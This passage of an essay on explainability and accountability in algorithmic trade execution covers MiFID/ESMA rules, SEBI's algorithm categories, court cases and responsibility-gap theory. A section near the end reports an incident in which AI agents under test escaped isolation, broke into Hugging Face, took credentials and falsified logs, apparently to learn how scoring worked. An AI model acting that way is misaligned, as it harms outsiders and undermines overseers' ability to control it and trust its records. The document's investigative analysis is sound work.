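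US clients have a more specific right to data. Since the SEC amended its Rule 606 in 2018, a client that leaves the price and timing of its orders to the broker can ask for a report on the past six months. The report gives monthly figures for each venue, such as how many orders the broker sent there, what proportion traded, and the average fee or rebate. The fund might learn that Exchange B received 8,000 of its child orders in March, filled 35 per cent of them and paid a rebate on most. It might then suspect that the router favours venues that pay rebates, but the averages would not show how the 400 shares were traded.

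In 2016 the SEC proposed separate figures for passive, neutral and aggressive orders, but it later dropped the idea. Without that split, a low fill rate could mean either that Exchange B is a poor venue or just that the router sends its passive orders there. Brokers don't have to produce the report for clients who send them less than $1 million of such orders a month on average. Those clients can ask for the venue of each order and the time of any trade, which is closer to a trace than what larger clients are entitled to.

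### What the records identify

EU investment firms must report each trade to their regulator with one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. Trading venues keep the same codes for every order they receive, including orders that are never executed. Under RTS 22, the standard for these reports, firms must give each algorithm its own code and may not reuse it. A regulator looking into a trade can therefore identify which algorithm to ask about.

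When several programs contributed to a trade, the firm reports only the code for the one primarily responsible, according to criteria it set beforehand. For the 400 shares, the code might identify the scheduling program, although a separate program set the price and the router chose the venue.

Article 17 of MiFID II lets regulators ask a firm to describe its strategies and provide the parameters and limits of its systems. The threshold of 2,000 shares is one such parameter, so a regulator could obtain the number that triggered the purchase, but the client whose money paid for it has no equivalent right.

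The UK is rewriting its version of the reporting rules. Laura Wiles, writing for Financial Institutions News, describes a consultation, which closed on 20 February 2026, on replacing RTS 22 to 24 with rules in the regulator's own handbook. The proposals would remove some fields from the reports and require firms to go back three years instead of five when correcting old reports. In the US, regulators rely on the Consolidated Audit Trail, which also leaves out an algorithm's settings.

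In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed requiring firms that trade futures by algorithm to keep their source code and make it available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

### What ESMA means by "explainable"

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's trading algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Article 9 requires the firm to carry out a yearly self-assessment of its algorithms and strategies, governance and approvals, business continuity plans and overall compliance. The risk management function has primary responsibility for the assessment, and senior management must approve it.

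Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II mentions artificial intelligence, but ESMA (2026) applies their existing articles to it in a supervisory briefing published on 26 February 2026. ESMA tells national supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in the yearly self-assessment. It also infers from Article 2 that "the algorithmic trading systems and algorithms should be explainable", and that a firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

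That conclusion seems broader than Article 2 supports. A compliance officer can have a general understanding of a neural network by knowing what data it reads, what its training rewarded and what limits apply to it, and still not know why it bought at 50.06. A firm could satisfy Article 2 with the kind of pipeline description that the post on CFA Institute's website calls a weak answer.

The part about AI's effect on decisions may call for more. But the briefing does not specify whether an explanation should cover typical behaviour or single decisions, who should receive it, or how anyone should check that it is faithful to the model. A supervisor would find little in the briefing to justify refusing a chart of feature attributions from a firm.

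ESMA's supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading is not binding, and supervisors can depart from it without giving reasons. It is still likely to matter in practice. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the briefing sets out what supervisors expect, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) drew attention to it in April.

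ESMA is more concrete about change. Firms must test an algorithm again after a material change, and ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an automatic process lowers the 2,000-share threshold by 1 per cent each week, and the firm retests only when a single update moves it by 10 per cent or more. No update will ever trigger a test, but after a year the threshold is

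$$2{,}000 \times 0.99^{52} \approx 1{,}186$$

and the algorithm pays the asking price far more readily than the version the firm approved. The firm could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it tested instead of the previous week's, in which case the 10 per cent limit would trigger a test after 11 weeks. The briefing also lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. For a firm that retrains every night, that would mean automating the tests.

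An investment firm that uses somebody else's algorithm stays "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. ESMA wants the firm's contract with the supplier to give the firm access to data, records and test documents, and to let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. But where the firm cannot directly control the supplier's system, ESMA accepts that it can meet some technical requirements by having the supplier promise in the contract to comply, so a firm may lawfully be responsible for a program it cannot inspect.

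If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm's executes it, both firms must comply with RTS 6. Each is responsible for its own part, and the standard does not require either firm to explain the whole order.

The EU's AI Act adds little here because it does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year, and that a system intended to interact directly with people may have to meet transparency duties. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only where a listed high-risk system was involved. Even if trading were added to the list, the right would cover only decisions that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so a pension fund would struggle to use it for a complaint about 400 shares.

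### Named people, hard limits and labelled boxes

RTS 6 still applied in the UK when the FCA reviewed ten trading firms, and the review introduced no new rules, as Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes. The FCA has been moving other inherited EU law into its own handbook. In 2024 it proposed to transfer the MiFID rules on conduct and internal controls without changing the policy behind them. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* describes further proposals to move parts of RTS 1 and RTS 7 and to revoke RTS 8, which concerns market-making.

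The UK also holds individuals responsible. When a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the senior manager in charge of that area if it can show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Firms must also certify each year that the people who approve new trading algorithms, or material changes to them, are fit for the role. Under these rules, an identified person should be able to justify letting an algorithm run, but doesn't have to explain any of its trades. A manager who insisted on tests, limits and clear reporting would probably have a good defence without knowing what caused any of them.

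In the US, FINRA has required people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register as securities traders since 2017. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker connected to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit limits and orders that look erroneous. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital.

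Under ESMA's briefing, a block that a trader can override does not count as a hard block. A limit on child orders alone is not enough either, because an algorithm can split a mistaken parent order into child orders that each look normal. Citigroup's $444 billion order illustrates this problem.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, distinguishes between transparent and opaque algorithms in its rules on algorithmic trading by retail investors, set out in a circular of 4 February 2025. An algorithm is a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and a user could replicate it, and a "black box" if the user does not know the logic and cannot replicate it. Black box providers must register as research analysts and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. Any change in the logic requires a new registration and a new report. Orders must also carry an identifier for the algorithm that produced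 them. SEBI postponed the framework several times before it took effect for all brokers on 1 April 2026.

SEBI's categories depend on what the user knows, so they mainly address secrecy. The rule about 2,000 shares would be a white box if the broker published it and a black box otherwise, even though the code would be the same. A neural network with published weights is harder to classify. It might count as a white box under SEBI's wording, because its logic is in a sense disclosed and any user with a computer could replicate its outputs, even though nobody could state the rule it follows. The research report is limited in a different way, because the provider writes it before the trades take place. It can explain why a strategy ought to work, which may help an investor decide whether to use it.

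### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract

In April 2017, two programs traded the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether those trades were binding.

Nobody disputed how the trades came about. Quoine ran a trading platform and also placed about 98 per cent of its market-making trades, which kept a steady supply of buy and sell orders available. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that read prices from other exchanges, which then stopped placing orders. Over six days the platform ran short of orders. Its software then classified two customers as no longer able to cover the ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

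By then the best offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the platform. There were too few orders, so the program used a built-in price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

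Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. These tests were hard to apply because no human at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening.

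Four of the five judges held that the court should look at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contract. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had a reasonable explanation. His program needed a price to keep running when there were no orders to read, and he had cut the figure from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge had found this opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. It also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work, but were not mistaken about the terms of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

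Jonathan Mance, dissenting, argued that the majority's test could hardly ever be met, because a programmer would have to foresee the particular error or believe that every possible trade at that price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clear because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

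The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the result, and a court should not give them one afterwards. Certainty has practical value here because B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance thought courts could protect such later buyers by refusing to undo a trade when it would harm them. His test seems fairer on these facts, where the price was absurd, but it would be harder to apply to a price 20 per cent away from the market, which might reflect either a malfunction or ordinary volatility.

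The two tests require different evidence. Under the majority's test, B2C2 won because its programmer could explain why he had chosen 10 bitcoin and the court believed him. A developer whose only reason for a threshold was that it was a round number might do worse. Under Mance's test, the reason for the setting matters much less, because the court looks at how the outcome appears to someone who knows the circumstances.

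The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which it defined as those that always give the same output for the same input. It treated this as equivalent to doing just what the programmer told the program to do, but a learned policy can meet the first description without meeting the second. Cheridito and Weiss's trained network is deterministic, yet neither of them wrote the rule it follows. A court that examined what they knew when they wrote the training code would learn what they rewarded, which may explain little about a particular trade. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses the problem for non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement. It also describes deterministic programs as applying rules that somebody programmed in advance, so a fixed neural network fits neither of its categories well.

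### Inferring intent from a program's design

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld a trader's conviction for spoofing and fraud, in a case where a programmer's reasons counted against him. Coscia had commissioned two programs to trade futures. In one round of copper trading, they offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices. These orders made demand appear to be growing, and the five contracts sold. The programs then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts and large sell orders totalling 184 contracts, and bought the five back at a lower price. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. In roughly ten weeks of 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

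The prosecution had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them. Cancelling proves little by itself, and he pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The court relied partly on the rules in his programs, which cancelled a large order after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds, when part of it traded, or when the small order on the other side had filled. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

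The results matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, while 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

Before the trial, the CFTC had asked Coscia why the programs cancelled large orders that were at risk of trading. He answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the cancellations reduced his risk. That could be a legitimate reason, since a trader whose order starts to fill may worry that the price is about to move against him, and an honest program might well cancel orders after a few milliseconds. The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. It was persuaded by the combination of rules that kept large orders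 from trading, a designer who explained their purpose, and a trading record consistent with that evidence.

The prosecution showed what the programs did over hundreds of thousands of orders and what Coscia had wanted them to do, so it did not need to explain any particular order. If a program instead learned in training that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them improved its reward, there would still be evidence of what it did, but there might be no written cancellation rule or instruction to a designer to show intent. A prosecutor might still show that the firm noticed the pattern and left the program running. EU law relies less on intent. Its Market Abuse Regulation treats algorithmic orders as manipulation if they have certain effects, such as giving a false signal about demand, so a regulator can act without finding out what anyone meant to do.

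### Whether the law should demand a reason for one trade

A critic could say that these rules and court decisions require firms to keep records and controls but seldom to explain a trade. The broker may be able to find within minutes that its algorithm was 2,100 shares behind schedule at 11:14, but no rule clearly requires it to tell the fund.

Lawmakers still have good reason to focus on records and controls. Automatic limits would have prevented most of the damage at Knight and Citigroup, while a duty to explain single trades would not have prevented any. Explaining every order would also require automation, since the parent orders in Beason and Wahal's data produced about 290 million child orders. A firm would have a program write the explanations, and clients would receive a great deal of fluent text that nobody had tested. Averages are also a better guide to a broker's quality than an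 account of one order, because the cost of a single order depends mostly on chance.

These arguments are strong against explaining every trade but much weaker against explaining one when a client asks. Such requests would be comparatively rare, and the principle is already in MiFID II, which lets clients demand proof that a broker followed its policy. Averages can also miss problems that a question about one order would reveal. Deutsche Bank's clients kept receiving fills while its router used a ranking more than a year old. A client entitled to know why an order had gone to a particular dark pool, and when the bank had last calculated the ranking, might have discovered the problem.

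A more modest duty might satisfy both sides. The law could require brokers to keep each version of an algorithm, its settings and the data it received for a fixed period, and to rerun a decision when a client or regulator asked. This would still be a record-keeping rule, but it would produce a causal explanation that someone could test. ESMA already expects firms to timestamp, approve and record every material change, but the existing rules do not clearly require a broker to keep the old program in working order or to store the prices its router received.

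Such a replay would still not justify the threshold, and the client would have to trust the broker to run the right version honestly, unless a regulator checked a sample. Firms would no doubt object to the cost, but their main objection to the CFTC's proposal would be weaker here because the code would never have to leave the broker.

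## Accountability when decisions are delegated to fast automated systems

A broker can rerun a decision and tell a client which input triggered a purchase, but somebody must still decide who should be held responsible for the result. Writers on automation worried about this long before firms used learned models to trade. They disagree about what makes responsibility hard to assign, and several of their arguments would hold even if everyone could explain the decision.

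### Many hands, learning machines and the nearest human

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which she revisited with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues in 2022. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. The other three are that developers can dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without accepting liability for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies the four barriers to a series of accidents with a computer-controlled radiation machine.

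These barriers can arise even when every model involved is transparent. In the example order, the fund's desk set a cap on volume, an algo wheel picked the broker, a developer chose the threshold of 2,000 shares, and another company may have supplied the volume forecast. The people responsible for each step could explain it and still truthfully say that the price the fund paid depended on the other steps.

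Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes a stronger claim about machines that learn. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

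A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody in such cases has enough control to be responsible, which he calls the responsibility gap.

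He also writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts ran close to their best performance, that would not rule out errors and so would not settle who is responsible for one. A broker has the same problem if it answers a complaint about a single order by citing good average results.

Brokers can execute trades without learning machines. A very short program can buy equal slices all day, and the most common type of execution algorithm still aims for the market's average price. Matthias's premise that society can't do without learning machines because simpler ones cannot handle the tasks therefore fits execution badly, though it may hold for exploring other planets. A broker that uses a learned policy has chosen it over a workable alternative, and it controlled that choice even if it could not predict each trade. It can also stop the policy from learning further, test it, and cap its orders. In 2015,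 the philosopher Deborah Johnson made the related argument that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on what people decide about responsibility, not on how complex the technology is.

Madeleine Clare Elish worries that responsibility will fall on the wrong person, rather than on nobody, as Matthias fears. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. The operators took much of the blame although they had limited control over how the system behaved, and this protected the technology's reputation. On a trading desk, the blame would most likely fall on whoever was monitoring the system.

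Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person supervising an automated system is often badly placed to help when it fails. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without practice, and automated systems tend to fail in the hard situations. A trader who used to work large orders by hand had a sense of when a market was behaving oddly. Someone who has only watched algorithms do this work may have to take over in unusually difficult conditions with much less experience.

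Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency often disappoints, because people may see inside a system without understanding it, or understand it without having the power to change anything. Disclosure can also make the important information hard to find among everything else. Deutsche Bank's best execution committee had reports that cast doubt on its routing rule but did not change the rule.

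### Liability without an explanation

The law can arguably make a broker pay for a bad trade that no one can explain. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Strict liability goes further and makes a person pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault. Under a similar rule for trade execution, whoever used an algorithm to execute a client's order would pay for the harm it caused, and being unable to explain what the algorithm did would be no defence.

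There are good reasons to make the broker pay for unexplained losses. The broker chose the algorithm and earns money from it. It can test and limit the algorithm, insure against losses, and spread the cost over all its clients, while the fund can do little except stop using the broker. Having to pay would also give the broker a reason to investigate these losses or choose a simpler algorithm.

The reply also shows a weakness in the 2004 argument: Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. It could be unjust to blame a developer for a trade she could not have predicted, but still fair to make her firm pay. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility that could apply to such machines. Holding an algorithm legally responsible would not help the fund much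 on its own, since the algorithm has no money and some person or firm would still have to provide it.

Liability also has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse it with responsibility, and focusing only on who must pay neglects other valuable aspects of responsibility, such as the answerability that Nissenbaum wrote about. A broker might treat payouts as a cost of doing business and never look for the fault, or turn away the orders most likely to go wrong, such as a large order in a thinly traded company. Even if clients don't have to prove fault, they still have to prove a loss, which may be harder in trade execution.

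### One bad trade and what accountability is for

Suppose a learned policy now executes the fund's order. At 14:20, with the share at 50.10, the policy buys 20,000 shares in 40 seconds at an average of 50.40. Five minutes later, the price is back at 50.12. A data supplier had sent a market volume figure that was ten times too high. An alert appeared on a trader's screen after 20 seconds, among the alerts for 300 other orders, and the trader paused the algorithm just as the buying ended.

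The fund may want its money back. A regulator may want to punish somebody, the broker's developers have to repair the program, and everyone would like to prevent the same thing from happening elsewhere. These purposes call for different explanations:

| Purpose | What somebody has to establish | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Whose algorithm bought the shares, and what they should have cost | A trace, and an estimate of the alternative price |
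| Punishment | What people knew, intended or neglected | An account of human decisions |
| Repair | What would have made the policy wait | A causal explanation of the program's decision |
| Prevention | What would limit similar harm, and who else is exposed | None for a simple limit, a causal explanation for a specific remedy |

With strict liability, the trace is enough to show that the broker owes the fund something, but the amount is less clear. The fund overpaid by 0.30 a share, or 6,000 in total, compared with the price before the burst, and by 5,600 compared with the price five minutes later. If patient buying would have pushed the price to 50.13, the figure is 5,400. These estimates are close only because the price fell back. If it had stayed at 50.40, the broker could have argued that the algorithm saved the fund money by buying just before a rise, and the fund could have argued that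 the algorithm caused the rise.

The two sides could avoid this argument by agreeing on a formula beforehand. For example, the broker might refund the difference whenever its algorithm pays over 0.5 per cent more than the price five minutes later. The gap here is 0.56 per cent, so the fund would get 5,600 and nobody would need to examine the model. The formula would sometimes pay out when the market had moved and the algorithm had done nothing wrong, and the broker would presumably raise its fees to cover that. Many funds might still prefer it to a dispute they can't win. The lawyer's reply therefore works well for compensation if the parties agree in advance how to measure a loss.

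A regulator needs to know very little about the network to decide on punishment. It would ask who approved a policy with no cap on its buying speed, whether the supplier had sent bad figures before, and whether anyone had noticed. It should be careful about blaming the trader, who did nothing for 20 seconds after the logged alert but had 300 other orders to watch.

The regulator might find that the broker had tested the policy thoroughly and set sensible limits, and that nobody could have expected the supplier's error. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, but he accepts the same outcome for ordinary accidents. He writes that if a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, we hold nobody responsible and society bears the cost. It is unclear why a blameless loss should be more troubling when the machine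 learned its behaviour, unless such losses become much more common.

Paying the fund 5,600 does not fix the system, and fixing it depends on explaining the decision. The developers can replay the decision with the correct volume figure and see whether the policy waits. If it does, they can add a check that rejects implausible figures. With a learned policy, that check may not be enough, because a smaller error combined with a narrow spread might produce the same burst again.

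Many safeguards work even when nobody knows what caused a failure. A cap of 2,000 shares a minute would have stopped nine-tenths of the buying. But other brokers may use the same supplier, and nobody can warn them until someone finds the cause. A broker that settles quietly has little reason to tell its competitors. Even within one firm, a correct explanation can be too narrow to prevent the next failure, as Knight Capital found after fixing only the system behind its 2011 loss.

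### Speed as a separate problem

An algorithm can be fully readable and still act too fast for anyone to review its decisions. A bank that assesses a loan with an opaque model, however, can give an officer a day to consider the result before telling the customer.

Traders could not approve child orders one at a time even if every execution algorithm were readable. Suppose a desk has 200 to 700 live orders, as in Azencott and colleagues' system, and each generates a child order every 40 seconds. The desk would face 5 to 18 decisions a second. Spending ten seconds on each would take the full attention of at least 50 people, and each child order would be approved ten seconds after the price that prompted it.

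Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, a person cannot check in real time whether its decisions are correct. Matthias likewise lists processing speed among the reasons human supervision of a machine can become impossible.

People can set limits on automated trades beforehand or reconstruct what happened afterwards. Someone setting a limit has time to think but doesn't know the circumstances in which it will apply. Because the limit has to be loose enough to allow legitimate trades, it will also let some harmful ones through. By the time people reconstruct a trade, they know the circumstances but can't undo the loss.

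Human intervention during trading falls between the two. If a faulty system loses money at a rate $r$, and a person takes time $t_n$ to notice and $t_s$ to stop it, the loss by then is

$$L = r\,(t_n + t_s)$$

At the average rate of Knight's losses, the firm would have lost about $10 million even if somebody had noticed the problem and stopped it within one minute. A readable program might help a person decide faster, but not in milliseconds. An automatic limit can cap the loss directly.

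Speed also changes where to look for a responsible person. No person chose to buy 20,000 shares at 14:20, so the person to look for is whoever decided, perhaps months earlier, that the policy could run without a cap on its buying speed. That person had time to consider the decision and can explain it. This seems to me the best answer to Matthias for trading, although it works only if the firm recorded who made the decision.

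### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone outside. The case is useful here because fast automated systems harmed an outsider, and several organisations then published accounts of their investigations.

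OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, but it did not know which model they used (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

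On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because the attacker had taken them, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

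Attribution took nine days from the start of the main intrusion and a week from its end. It relied on an identifier that two firms both had in their records, much as a broker and an exchange can match their logs using a shared order number. This did not require understanding why the agents had acted.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to one of these tests. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to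 an earlier response.

Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and used AI to rebuild the timeline within hours. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company to give an independent account of the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had joined the exchange, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

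Much was still uncertain. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. They believe they had just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments, and METR could not rule out that agents had altered other records without leaving a trace.

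There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and they made mistakes that took some time to catch. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

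The investigators agreed much more about what happened than about why. Hugging Face later concluded from its reconstruction that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why so many joined in, but this question was outside METR's agreed scope.

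These gaps matter a great deal for prevention, though they would hardly matter for compensation, because the matching credentials had already shown whose agents were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

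The comparison with trading holds for how investigators joined records across firms, and for how staff saw alerts without understanding them. It fails on attribution because an exchange can identify which member sent an order as soon as it arrives. A fund would not wait a week to learn which firm's algorithm had traded. A normal execution algorithm also doesn't try to falsify its own log, and it works on an order that the client chose to give, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to anything similar.

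The break-in was easier to investigate than a disputed trade in two ways. The agents had written down their reasoning, which is useful evidence even though stated reasons can differ from the real ones, while a learned execution policy leaves only numbers. Everyone could also agree that something had gone wrong, as they could after the failure at Knight Capital.

### AI agents on the trading desk

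St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them employed for a while. They have an interest in thinking so, but their view fits the UK survey, in which few financial firms used or planned to use agents for such tasks. Brokers have also begun to discuss the controls they would need for agents. In *AI's Next Flash Crash?*, Dempster (2026), a director at the broker TradeStation whose job includes AI automation, argues that brokers must change their control frameworks before the market forces them to.

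These views concern whether agents should trade and under what controls, but not who would answer for a bad trade. The traders' point about relationships is relevant here because a client who has dealt with the same person for years has someone to call and question, which a refund formula doesn't provide. But if that person only supervises an agent, they may be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

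In the EU, an investment firm already bears full regulatory responsibility for an algorithm it buys from a supplier, whether the algorithm is a short written rule or a language model. That responsibility does not determine who finally pays. A broker could refund its client and then, if its contract allowed, try to recover the money from the company that supplied the model.

Agents would make trading decisions harder to reconstruct, because many of the trading agents that Xia and colleagues survey store past experiences and adapt their behaviour to them. To replay such an agent's decision, a firm would have to keep the model, the market data and the contents of the agent's memory at that moment. If the model ran on a supplier's computers and the supplier had since retired that version, the firm could not replay the decision.

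Agents at different firms might also negotiate. Suppose a fund's agent asks a broker's agent to "finish quickly", and the broker's agent takes this as permission to trade faster than usual. No person at either firm chose the words or the interpretation. Both firms could produce a complete log and still disagree about what the fund had instructed. They would do better to agree beforehand which messages count as instructions and which firm bears the loss from a misunderstanding.
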